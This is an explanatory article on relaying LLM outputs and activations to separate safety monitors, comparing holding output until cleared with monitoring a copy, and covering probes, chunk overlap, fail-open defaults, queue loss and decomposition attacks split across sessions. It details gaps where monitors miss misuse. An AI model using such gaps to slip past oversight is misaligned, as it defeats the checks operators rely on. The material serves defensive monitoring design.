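# Sending a language model's outputs and internal features to a separate monitor before the user receives them

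## How an answer travels from model to client, and where a relay sits

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Companies offer these models as online services that take a request from a person or another program and return an answer. Some users ask for help with things the provider forbids, such as breaking into computer systems. Providers train their models to refuse, but users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the training. Many services therefore add a monitor, a separate system that reads some record of the exchange and returns a score, a verdict or an alert.

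A relay is a proxy layer between the software that runs the model and the client, the program or person that sent the request and receives the answer. The relay gives the monitor a copy of the answer. It can hold the answer until the monitor responds or deliver it to the client without waiting.

### From prompt to stream

A serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, is the software that runs the model and produces text for many users at once. Suppose a user asks a service running on vLLM to write a fake payroll-office email that will get a colleague named Dana Okafor to give up her password. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what happens to such a request. The engine gives it a unique ID, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and puts it in a queue. When its turn comes, the model processes all the prompt's tokens, usually in a single pass,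 and the engine uses the result to pick the first token of the answer. Each later pass normally adds one more token. The answer ends when it reaches a length limit or when the model produces either a special end token or a stop phrase chosen by the client.

*LLMRunner* (2026), a paper on testing the speed of serving engines, explains that the model generates one token at a time because each token depends on all the tokens before it. When the first word of Dana's email is ready, the rest has not been written yet, so a monitor that judges the whole email has to wait for the model to finish.

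A monitor can also read the model's activations. These are long lists of numbers, one for each token the model processes, that each layer revises on every pass. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library for running probes, small classifiers that read activations, on live traffic. Since the activations come before the token they lead to, a probe can in principle flag an answer before any harmful text exists.

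Activations are awkward to collect, though, because users share each pass. Running the model for one person at a time would waste most of the hardware, so the engine uses continuous batching, which advances many requests together and lets new ones join as others finish. Gordic describes how vLLM lays all the requests end to end in a "super sequence" and masks them from each other, so that no user's text affects another's. Each layer's activations therefore form a single table with one row per token, and a row that belongs to Dana's email on this pass may belong to a stranger's homework on the next. To track which rows belong to whom, Khatri's library goes through the scheduled requests in order at every step and assigns each one as many rows as it has tokens in that pass.

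A monitor can let harmful answers through if it mixes up activation readings from different requests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, built a framework that checks activations inside vLLM and refuses a request when a rule fires. To test it, they removed the parts that tie each reading to its request and clear old readings when a new request arrives. Under ordinary batching, the framework then let through 878 answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, that the intact version refused under the same rules.

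Text is easier to handle than internal features because the engine already sorts new tokens by request and turns them back into words. By default, OpenAI generates the entire output before sending it in a single response. A client can also ask for streaming, which sends pieces of the answer over an open connection while the model is still writing. Streaming shortens the reader's wait, but the monitor then has to judge a series of fragments instead of one finished answer. OpenAI warns developers in *Streaming API responses* that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. For example, the first line of Dana's email could also appear in a real payroll notice.

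Zhang and colleagues call the moment when text leaves for the client its release. Until then, tokens and activations stay inside the serving system and the operator can discard them, but released text can't be taken back. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, therefore builds a text filter that examines each chunk, a run of consecutive tokens, before forwarding it. A filter that examined chunks after sending them would recognise a forbidden pattern too late to withhold the chunk that completes it.

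### What the relay can forward

A relay for text sits at this release point. For example, a commercial gateway from the software company Kong can send traffic to a checking service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the gateway collects a set number of tokens, such as 50, and sends them for evaluation while more tokens arrive. A smaller number allows quicker rejections but requires more calls to AWS. The operator also chooses whether AWS receives only the user's words or the full exchange, including the model's answers and the system's instructions. By default, the gateway checks only the model's input, not its answers.

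Such a relay receives only text. To forward anything about activations, it needs a helper inside the engine. Khatri notes that the usual extension points of vLLM and SGLang expose only the model's final scores for the next token, not the outputs of earlier layers.

Between them, a relay and its helper can forward four kinds of material. Suppose that the model complies with the request about Dana and also calls a tool that would send the email:

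| Material | What the monitor might receive |
|---|---|
| Raw output | The whole email, with Dana's name and the false link, and the tool call that would send it |
| Excerpt | The one sentence that asks for the password, with the name and the link blanked out |
| Extracted features | The number 0.94, a probe's score for phishing |
| Metadata | A scrambled account ID, the time 02:14, a length of 163 tokens, the tool name "send_email" |

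Raw output is the text or tool calls exactly as the model produced them. Sending it leaves the judgement to the monitor, which can look for harms that nobody anticipated when setting up the relay. An excerpt is a selected or redacted part of the raw output, so whatever selects it has already done some of the detecting. If the excerpt includes a greeting but omits a sentence that discloses a password, even a very good monitor will find nothing wrong.

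Extracted features are numbers that stand in for the text. They can come from the activations, like the probe's score, or from the output, like a count of links. The monitor can compare 0.94 with a threshold or with the same user's earlier scores, but it cannot read the email to check whether the probe was right. Khatri's library partly prevents content from leaking alongside such numbers. It logs the shape of the activations rather than the activations themselves, and it strips the prompt text from reports to an outside address unless the operator chooses otherwise. Khatri still notes that activations and probe verdicts derive from what the user wrote, and that reading them for every request raises privacy questions.

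Metadata covers everything about the exchange except its content. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format for recording LLM traffic, has standard fields for the model's name, the token counts, the reason the answer ended and the conversation it belonged to. Including the messages is optional, and the format marks them as likely to contain sensitive information. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a stable identifier for each end user, made by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI can trace repeated misuse to one person without learning who it is. The metadata for Dana's email wouldn't reveal that it is a fraud, but a pattern such as forty calls to the same tool in an hour, from one account at two in the morning, might.

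### Four degrees of "external"

Zhang and colleagues keep the model, the engine, the detectors and the rules in one serving system and assume that nobody has compromised any of them. An external monitoring environment, where monitors run apart from the engine, makes it possible to drop part of that assumption, and how much can be dropped depends on how separate the environment is from the engine.

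The smallest step is to run the monitor as a separate process on the same machine. The monitor then has its own memory and can crash or restart while the engine keeps running. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) proposes a monitor of this kind, which runs in parallel with the model and reads each step of its reasoning as it appears. The monitor returns a flag, the type of error, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If it flags an error, it interrupts the model. The design targets faulty reasoning rather than misuse, but a monitor for misuse would be connected the same way. However, when vLLM's core runs in its own process, Khatri's library has to collect the activations after each output instead of reading them immediately, so a verdict can arrive a step late.

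Running the monitor on another machine gives it separate hardware and a separate operating system. The monitor no longer competes with the model for memory and processors, and an intruder who takes over the serving machine does not automatically control the monitor. The intruder may still control what the monitor reads, since the relay can forward only what the engine sends it.

The monitor can run on a separate network, with only the relay's data passing between it and the serving cluster. Staff with a login to the cluster then need not have one for the monitor, and a break-in at the monitor does not give an intruder a path to the model's weights.

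If another organisation runs the monitor, it is under different people, incentives and legal control from the model. Kong's gateway can send text to AWS, and agentgateway, a similar proxy, can send it to Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, whichever company's model produced it. The model's provider can then no longer quietly rewrite the monitor or its records, but a company the user may never have heard of now holds the user's words.

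These degrees usually occur together, but they don't have to. An outside organisation could run its monitor in a sealed environment on the provider's machine and rely on attestation (a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code is running) instead of physical distance.

### Misses, false alarms and silence

Two rates describe how well a monitor detects misuse. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags:

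recall = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases

false-positive rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Recall is measured over harmful exchanges and the false-positive rate over harmless ones, so when misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If 200 of a million exchanges are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 180 of them but also flags 9,998 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises the correct share to about 15%. At the 1% rate, a service that refuses every flagged answer would annoy thousands of innocent users to stop 180 harmful exchanges. If it sent flagged cases to a slower check instead, the false positives would only add to that check's workload.

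Zhang and colleagues used a policy based on probes to cut the share of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer from 39.4% to 3.3%, a reduction of about 92%. Refusals of safe requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. Those requests came from XSTest, a set written to resemble dangerous ones, so refusals would probably rise less on ordinary traffic. The attacks were standard ones, and a user who studied the probes might succeed more often.

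Measurements from live services are scarce. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on machine learning of all kinds in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026). Of the 78 that present a method or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production, and 45 include no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence they found came from vendors and other non-academic sources.

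A monitor may give no answer because it has crashed or is too slow. A system that then delivers the output fails open, and one that withholds it fails closed. Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the response has the normal success code plus an error message in one of its fields. A developer who doesn't check that field will not notice that the output was unfiltered. Zhang and colleagues chose to fail closed. When they deliberately removed evidence from 416 requests, every one ended in a fixed refusal. Khatri leaves the choice to the operator and suggests failing open for quality checks and failing closed for safety gates.

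A monitor can also return no verdict because the answer ended before the check was due. One policy that Zhang and colleagues tested checks an answer once, after 64 tokens, so it never checks shorter answers. Because this isn't a malfunction, their framework requires the operator to specify separately whether to allow or refuse such answers.

### Three questions and four views

Anyone who builds a relay has to decide when to deliver the output, what to forward and who receives it. Four views dominate the discussion:

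- Hold the output: the client should receive nothing that a separate monitor has not cleared, whether the relay holds whole answers or, as in *SentGuard* (2026), one sentence at a time.
- Monitor a copy: the client should receive the output at once, while the monitor reads a duplicate and the provider acts on what it finds afterwards.
- Send internal features: the monitor should receive numbers computed from the model's activations, which are cheap to read and may show what the text hides.
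- Keep content inside: the users' words should stay in the serving environment, and outsiders should get at most verdicts, features or metadata.

Of these views, only holding and copying conflict directly. For any given piece of text, a provider must choose between holding it until the monitor has checked it (inline monitoring) and delivering it while the monitor receives a copy (asynchronous monitoring). This choice also partly determines what happens when the monitor doesn't respond, because a relay that has already delivered the text cannot fail closed. Sending features concerns what to forward and works with either timing. Keeping content inside mainly concerns who receives it. A provider could satisfy three of the views at once by holding every answer, running probes on its own machines and sending an outside auditor only the scores.

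Existing products and designs combine different monitoring arrangements. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a setting with two timings. The default scans each chunk before the user gets it, and the alternative sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once a background scan finds a problem. *A Functional Software Reference Architecture for LLM-Integrated Systems* (Bucaioni, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), a general blueprint for software built on LLMs, includes both a guardrail that checks inputs inline and a monitoring component that gathers measurements asynchronously. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) discusses cascades, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. In this paper, probes on the activations make the first check, and a separate LLM judges the text of the uncertain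 cases.

OpenAI varies the timing by user. It sorts requests to its models by risk, and when a user appears to be breaking its rules, it may delay that user's stream while it runs further checks. The user then sees the text only if the checks pass. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that user's identifier.

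## The case for holding output until a separate monitor clears it

The main argument for holding output is that nobody can take it back after delivery. A user who receives the fake payroll email to Dana Okafor will still have it even if the provider closes the account a minute later. A program that receives the answer may have stored it or passed it on by then. A tool call can cause harm even sooner, because the message reaches Dana's inbox as soon as "send_email" runs. A late verdict can't protect Dana from that message, though it may help the provider stop the user's next attempt.

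A separate monitor has practical advantages over training the model to refuse more reliably. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference* that a provider can update the monitor without retraining the model, and that retraining may be impossible for a company that rents its model through another firm's API. One monitor can also serve several models. Liao notes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a post from the network company Cloudflare, that AI companies build different safety features into their models. A developer who uses several of them gets uneven protection unless a common layer checks them all.

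An operator can also secure a separate monitor separately from the model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* documents a relay in which each detector has its own address, access token and encryption settings, and the serving engine needs no changes. But when several models share a monitor, a jailbreak that evades it removes that protection from all of them, leaving only their own training to stop the request.

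### Buffer, check, release

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, part of the manual for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives the hold-and-release procedure in detail:

1. The relay collects new tokens until it has a full chunk, by default 200 tokens.
2. It puts the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in front of the new ones and runs the checks on the combined text.
3. If the text passes, the client receives the new tokens only.
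4. If the text fails, the client receives an error message and the stream ends.

For the second chunk, the monitor reads tokens 151 to 400 and the client receives tokens 201 to 400. An operator has to switch this procedure on, because NeMo Guardrails by default sends each chunk before checking it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the opposite default in OpenAI's guardrails library, where all checks finish before the user sees any output.

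The chunks overlap because a chunk can end anywhere. Suppose one chunk of Dana's email ends with "To receive your salary on time, reply with your" and the next begins with "password before noon". Neither half explicitly asks for a password, but the overlap lets the monitor read the whole sentence. By then the client already has the first half, which is harmless without the second.

Leaking even part of a secret may be harmful. Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a design record for a content management system, describes an access key split across two chunks of output. A filter that redacts each chunk separately misses the key, and checking overlapping chunks would detect it only after the first part had been sent. Netresearch therefore adopted a holdback buffer, which withholds the newest characters until enough text has followed to show that they aren't part of a secret.

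Besides releasing or terminating an output, a monitor can redact parts of it, which generally requires holding the output first. AWS does not support masking sensitive information in the mode that delivers chunks before scanning them. A LangWatch gateway can rewrite a complete answer but can only flag a streamed one.

Chunk size affects how well a monitor can judge the text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lets developers set how many characters accumulate between checks, with a default of 50. At a setting of three, the greeting "Hello, I am an agent" comes out in pieces such as "Hel" and "lo, ", which a monitor couldn't judge on their own. A proxy from Cisco avoids such fragments by holding roughly the first thousand characters, then rescanning all the text so far whenever it has grown by another 500. But frequent checks may be less thorough. The proxy doesn't call its LLM judge for every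 chunk, so these rescans only match the text against fixed patterns.

When a relay ends a stream early, it needs to signal to the client that the answer is incomplete. Microsoft marks such an answer with the finish reason "content_filter", and Cisco's proxy closes the stream in the provider format the client expects. Without such a signal, a program could save a partial answer as if it were complete.

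### Whole answers and growing ones

A relay that waits for the complete answer instead of streaming it gives the monitor the most evidence. An unfinished answer can lead the monitor to pass harmful text or block harmless text. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins by calling poaching illegal and harmful to local communities, continues with "However", and then provides a step-by-step guide. The sentence "The scammer poses as the payroll office and asks for the password" could begin either a set of instructions or a warning to staff.

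Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on complete responses, then tested how well they judged the same kind of responses token by token. They compared these classifiers with their own Streaming Content Monitor, published in June 2025, which they trained for unfinished text. The scores below include macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

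| Monitor | Text it judged | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 7 billion | Complete | 92.3% | 6.7% | 92.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, 7 billion | Growing | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.6 |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | Growing | 97.2% | 2.3% | 97.5 |
| Ordinary classifier, 1.5 billion | Complete | 98.3% | 1.9% | 98.2 |

When the larger ordinary classifier checked text as it grew, it caught more harmful responses than before but also flagged over a third of the harmless ones, probably because each new token gave it another chance to err. Ordinary traffic might trigger fewer false alarms, since more than a third of the harmless responses in the dataset answered harmful prompts. Even so, an operator who connects a standard classifier to a stream should expect results that differ from its published scores.

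To train a monitor that copes with unfinished text, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every word. An LLM first judged each sentence. In harmful sentences, a simple rule then labelled the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. The monitor learned to score each token from the text so far and, at the same time, to score the complete response from its last token. A further term in the training objective links the two scores by rewarding a high value of

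1 − *r* + *r* × *t*

where *r* is the harm score of the response and *t* is the highest harm score of any token in it. The value falls towards zero only when the monitor rates the response as harmful but finds no harmful token. This pushes the token scores to reflect where the whole response is heading. After training, the developers remove the part that scores complete responses, and the rest follows the live stream. It ends the answer once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. As they raised *k*, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

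The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, or about 75 words into a response of typical length for the dataset. It also beat the whole-response classifier of the same size, but the smaller whole-response classifier scored 98.2, higher than any version of the streaming monitor. The test responses came from the same dataset as the training responses, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may miss kinds of harm that the dataset lacks.

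StreamGuard, released in April 2026, goes further and estimates how harmful the likely continuations of the model's text would be. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor that looks for the point where text becomes harmful may pass this fragment, since it contains no instructions yet. StreamGuard should give it a high score because its likely continuations are harmful.

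To train StreamGuard, four language models each write four continuations of each selected response fragment, and an existing safety classifier scores the 16 completed responses between 0 and 1. The average score becomes the fragment's training target. If twelve continuations score 1 and four score 0, StreamGuard learns to give that fragment 0.75. A complete response keeps its known label. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even when it comes from a harmful response, because most ways of continuing it are harmless. Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier system that also checks partial outputs, instead learned from the final label of the whole response. StreamGuard's targets depend on the classifier that scores the continuations, so it may inherit that classifier's mistakes.

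Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on four public datasets (WildGuardTrain, Aegis2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails) and tested how well it recognised harmful responses in six: HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest-Resp, WildGuardTest and Aegis2.0. The 8-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 81.9 while reading one token at a time. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor of the same size that looks for the point where text turns harmful, reached 80.4. Its sister model, which reads complete responses, reached 83.6, so seeing the whole answer still appears to help a little. These scores are probably a better guide to live performance than the 97.5 on FineHarm, because most of the tests come from sources that other teams built.

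A separate test measured timing on 813 harmful responses in which annotators had marked where the harm begins:

| Monitor | Triggered by the end of the marked sentence | Triggered later | Never triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict setting) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard achieved this with a false-positive rate of 4.5% on harmless responses that resemble dangerous ones, against 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it triggered in time on 95.1% of the harmful responses, but its false-positive rate rose to 6.8%.

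The protection provided by a trigger "in time" depends on how the relay delivers text. If the relay holds text a sentence at a time, a trigger by the end of the marked sentence keeps that whole sentence from the user. If it sends each token immediately, the user may have read nearly all of the sentence before the trigger. Neither Li's team nor Kavumba's tested against users who keep rewording a request until something gets through, so both sets of figures may overstate performance against determined misuse.

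### A gateway and an orchestrator

Cloudflare's AI Gateway sits between a developer's application and the companies that supply its models. As Liao describes it, the gateway first sends the user's prompt to Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta that runs on Cloudflare's computing service. If the prompt passes, the gateway forwards it to the chosen model and checks the answer the same way before the user gets it. The developer chooses whether to ignore, flag or block each category of harm. In Liao's example, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data without detection. Llama Guard classifies the prompt as a non-violent crime, and the gateway rejects it before it reaches OpenAI.

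Whether the gateway holds a streamed answer depends on the web address the developer uses. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated in August 2026, the gateway's own addresses collect the full answer, check it and return it in one piece. Through Cloudflare's general API, the client receives the whole stream whatever the check finds, and the gateway only logs the result. If the guard model doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request when the developer has set any category to "block", but lets it proceed unchecked when categories are only set to "flag". Cloudflare also leaves out Llama Guard's category for abuse of code-running tools, so a developer worried about that kind of misuse needs another check.

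*Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes a Red Hat system that coordinates a model on vLLM with several monitors, called detectors, each running as its own web service. One detector might be a classifier for hateful language, and another might match the format of credit card numbers. The orchestrator sends the user's message to the detectors first. If one finds a problem, the user gets a warning and the message never reaches the model. Otherwise the model answers, the detectors check the answer, and the user receives either the answer or a warning instead. An operator can add any detector that accepts requests in the same format, which makes it fairly easy to respond to a new kind of misuse.

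For streamed answers, the project's design record, *ADR 005*, specifies that the orchestrator groups tokens into larger units, such as sentences, and returns each unit only after the detectors have run on it. Detectors that need the entire output are an exception, because their results arrive just before the stream closes, when the client already has the text. The developers considered returning the whole output and the results together in such cases but decided that this would defeat the purpose of streaming. An operator who relies on a whole-output detector is therefore not holding streamed text until that detector has checked it.

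Red Hat now classifies the orchestrator as legacy and directs users to NeMo Guardrails. Red Hat's edition of the orchestrator supports only a chunker that treats the whole document as one piece, so it can't release output sentence by sentence as the design record describes.

### Tool calls and structured outputs

Holding output has less of a downside for tool calls than for prose, because a client can't usefully run half a call. Models commonly write calls in JSON, a text format that puts named values inside matching brackets. If a relay releases part of a JSON object and then ends the stream, the brackets never close, and the client's software may fail to read the object or crash. By default, Anthropic buffers and validates each value in a tool call before sending it. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes an option that skips this step so that long values start arriving sooner,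 and warns that the client may then receive partial or invalid JSON.

Redaction can break structured output too. If the relay replaces a number with the word "removed", the brackets still match, but a program that expects a number may reject the result. Red Hat's orchestrator has detectors that test whether text is valid JSON and whether it fits a given template. An operator could run a similar test after each redaction.

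A relay built for prose may not check tool calls at all. LangWatch's gateway skips its check of the response when the model returns a tool call, because there is no text to evaluate. *ADR 005* describes a design that returns a warning when an answer has no ordinary text. Either relay could catch Dana's email in a chat reply and miss the same email inside a call to "send_email". LangWatch advises operators who want to control tool calls to check the contents of those calls separately. Cisco's proxy holds the pieces of a tool call until it has inspected the finished stream.

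Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for creating AI agents, can hold an agent's tool calls until an outside monitor clears them. Before using a tool, the agent sends the monitor the recent conversation, its reason for choosing the tool, and the exact values it plans to enter. The monitor then allows or blocks the call. In an example from Microsoft, a user asks the agent to email a customer called John Doe. The planned message has the right recipient, but its BCC field contains "hacker@evil.com", so the monitor blocks the call. The monitor could not have detected this problem from the conversation alone. Microsoft also offers its security product Defender as a ready-made monitor for these checks (Microsoft, 2026).

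The hold lasts one second at most. If the monitor hasn't answered by then, the agent makes the call by default. Microsoft lets administrators block the call instead when the monitor is late or returns an error. For a tool that sends money or deletes files, proceeding without the monitor's approval would defeat much of the purpose of holding the call.

### Text that has already gone out

Critics of chunk-by-chunk checking object that early chunks may pass before a later one shows that the answer as a whole is harmful. The system then has to retract text the user has already seen, which is the problem that holding output is meant to prevent.

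Some services leave it to the client to remove flagged text. When a developer turns on output checks for streamed answers, the gateway company Portkey runs them after the stream ends and sends the results in a final message. The gateway takes no action on the results, so the developer's software has to hide or replace the text. This can work in a company's own chat window, although a quick user may already have copied the answer. It is a weak defence against misuse, because a person seeking harmful help may control the client and can ignore the message.

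Holding the whole answer until the monitor clears it removes the need for retraction. An operator that releases the answer in chunks may still have to retract chunks the monitor cleared earlier, and how much harm those can do depends on the request. The greeting of a phishing email is useless without the rest, but if a monitor recognises a dangerous procedure only at step six, the user already has the first five steps. An operator can reduce this risk by holding complete answers on the most dangerous subjects and releasing other answers one sentence at a time.

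StreamGuard's timing test gives a rough idea of what the extra wait would gain. A relay that held one sentence at a time would have stopped 92.6% of the harmful responses before the marked sentence reached the user. A relay that held the complete answer could also have stopped the 2.5% that triggered the monitor late, for a total of 95.1%. The other 4.9% would have reached the user either way.

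## The case for delivering at once and monitoring a copy

Holding output until it has been checked delays every user, although few exchanges are harmful. In the earlier example, 200 of a million were. If a check adds half a second to each answer, users wait a combined 139 hours over those million exchanges, nearly all of it for harmless answers. The delay grows when the client is an agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, because each step may have to wait for a check. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that checking every step with a second LLM is often impractical because of the cost and the delay.

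Asynchronous monitoring avoids the delay of checking each output before the user receives it. The monitor still needs hardware, so the approach saves time more than money. Its supporters also expect better detection, because the monitor can examine more evidence when no user is waiting for it to finish.

### What a monitor can do without a deadline

A monitor that holds up delivery has to be fast, which usually means small. Copilot Studio, for example, gives an outside monitor one second to judge a tool call. A monitor that reads a copy can take a minute or wait until the session ends, so it can use a larger model and compare the exchange with the same account's requests from last week.

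That history matters because some misuse is hard to recognise in any single exchange. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, he asked ChatGPT how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things, but not how to build a bomb. In the paper's tests, detectors that judge one prompt at a time were much worse at catching harmful tasks split into ordinary-looking questions than at catching jailbreaks. Refusal training has the same weakness. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the paper's harmful questions when asked directly, but 48% of the innocent-looking parts they were split into.

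Brown and colleagues propose a "stateful" defence, which keeps a record of each account's past prompts and answers and evaluates them together. If the combined evidence suggests misuse, the provider blocks that user. They call the approach promising but conclude that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

Suppose the person targeting Dana Okafor asks for a sample payroll notice on Monday, a login page for a class project on Wednesday, and advice on making reminders sound urgent on Friday. Holding Monday's answer for a check wouldn't help, because the evidence against it doesn't exist until Friday. A monitor that kept a copy of Monday's answer can review it again then.

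The user may also start a new chat for each question. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, therefore search the user's other sessions for related questions, which a guard model judges together with the current one. An ordinary search looks for similar wording or topics, so it would probably not connect a payroll notice with a login page. They trained a small search model to group questions by the task they serve. On tasks kept out of its training, this model found related questions better than much larger general-purpose models did, and every guard model they tested caught more harmful requests with it than with the other trained search models.

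The search model has only 22 million parameters and could probably run before delivery too, so a provider doesn't have to monitor a copy just to use history. Copying mainly gives the monitor time to reread a long record with a large model and revise old verdicts.

The provider has to know which exchanges come from the same user. OpenAI's user identifiers do not carry over between its interfaces or between sessions, so developers have to attach the same one each time. A user who opens a second account starts with a clean record unless the provider can link the two accounts.

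### How the copy reaches the monitor

The relay puts the copy in a queue instead of calling the monitor directly and waiting for a reply, which would make the client wait too. A separate program, the consumer, takes items from the queue and passes them to the monitor as fast as the monitor can process them. The queue needs a maximum size, because otherwise a slow monitor would let it grow until the machine ran out of memory.

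Undercurrent, the library that Khatri released in November 2026, supports both inline and asynchronous monitoring. It copies activations, but a queue for text works the same way. The operator specifies in a configuration file which layers and tokens each probe reads and how it runs. One request can have both kinds of probe. In Khatri's example, an inline probe reads the last token of the prompt and can stop the request, while an asynchronous probe reads every second token of the answer and only observes.

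By default, an inline probe can take as long as it needs. The operator can instead set a timeout, such as 250 milliseconds, after which the probe fails open or closed. A probe that kept timing out would add this wait to every token it reads, so after five failures in a row, the Undercurrent library's circuit breaker switches the probe back to the default mode and sends a warning. This is an odd remedy for a slow probe, because the default mode has no time limit and the waits could get longer.

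In vLLM, a timed wait for one user's probe also stalls everyone else in the batch, because they share each pass through the model. Khatri advises against such waits when many requests run at once. A relay that holds finished text outside the engine does not stall the batch.

An asynchronous probe makes the engine wait only if the operator chooses that. For each request, Undercurrent gives the probe a separate queue with a single consumer, so it reads the tokens in order. The queue holds 32 items by default. When the answer ends, the probe has up to 30 seconds to process what remains before it gives a final verdict. The separate queues keep one user's very long answer from pushing out another user's data, though they all share the same pool of workers.

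Undercurrent then writes the verdict to a log file or sends it by webhook, an automatic message to a web address. If the receiving system is down, Undercurrent retries at increasing intervals and eventually saves the message to a local file. An asynchronous probe cannot stop the answer itself, so the operator has to connect its alerts to something that can act on them.

### When the monitor falls behind

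If activations arrive faster than the probe can process them, the queue fills up. Undercurrent can then discard the oldest item (the default), discard the newest, or make the engine wait for space. Khatri tested all three policies with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. The queue held only four items. Each run offered the probe 1,008 activations:

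| When the queue was full | Activations processed | Activations lost | Tokens per second | Time to last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probe, for comparison | – | – | 21.3 | 2.96 s |
| Discard the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 | 2.67 s |
| Discard the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 | 2.69 s |
| Make the engine wait | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 | 5.96 s |

Discarding data changed generation speed by amounts small enough to be noise, but it lost about half of the activations. Making the engine wait preserved all of them but cut throughput by 53%.

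These results follow from the two speeds. When a monitor is too slow for a long period, the share of data it loses is roughly

1 − (items the monitor can process per second ÷ items that arrive per second)

The probe could process 10 activations per second, but about 21 arrived, which gives a loss of about 52%. A larger queue only postpones the loss. Undercurrent's default queue of 32 places would have taken about three seconds to fill, so these short answers would have lost almost no activations, but an answer of a thousand tokens would still have lost about half.

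Khatri ran the test on a laptop CPU with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The policies should behave the same way elsewhere, but the speeds will differ. In a separate test on the same laptop, eight small classifiers ran asynchronously and never had more than one activation waiting. Khatri makes no claims about graphics processors (GPUs), where the model produces tokens much faster and the same classifiers might fall behind. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on a separate GPU, alongside a far larger model served by SGLang. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the number of tokens generated by 0.6%. This suggests that monitoring need not slow a large service much if the monitor has its own hardware.

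A probe may still judge an answer correctly after losing half of its activations, since the rest may still contain signs of misuse. If a text monitor loses a whole answer from its queue, nobody checks that answer or learns that it was missed. Undercurrent counts every lost activation, so an operator can set an alarm for rising losses. A text service can also write its copies to disk and let the monitor catch up at night, if its retention rules allow it.

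### What cloud filters promise about text already shown

Several commercial filters let developers choose whether to check text before or after delivery. When Microsoft (2023) announced its Asynchronous Filter for OpenAI models on Azure, only approved customers could use it, because some harmful content might reach users. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as available to all customers. The filter adds no delay, and Microsoft promises that it will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers act on these signals, for example by redacting text already on the screen.

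A thousand characters is enough for some kinds of misuse. The email to Dana was 163 tokens, or roughly 650 characters, so all of it could arrive before the signal. Microsoft's messages include a running count of the characters the filter has fully checked. A cautious developer could show text only up to that point, but this would bring back the delay that the mode is meant to avoid.

LiteLLM, a proxy that connects applications to many different models, goes further. Its logging-only mode passes the answer along without waiting for a scan and never changes what the client receives. The four services below all deliver text before checking it, but they differ in what they do about a violation:

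| Setting | What the client can receive before the check ends | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Asynchronous Filter | Each token as the model produces it | The stream stops, with a signal within about 1,000 characters |
| AWS, asynchronous mode | Each chunk as soon as it is ready | AWS blocks later chunks |
| NVIDIA, default mode | One unchecked chunk, normally 200 tokens | The stream ends with an error |
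| LiteLLM, logging only | The whole answer | The log records the violation |

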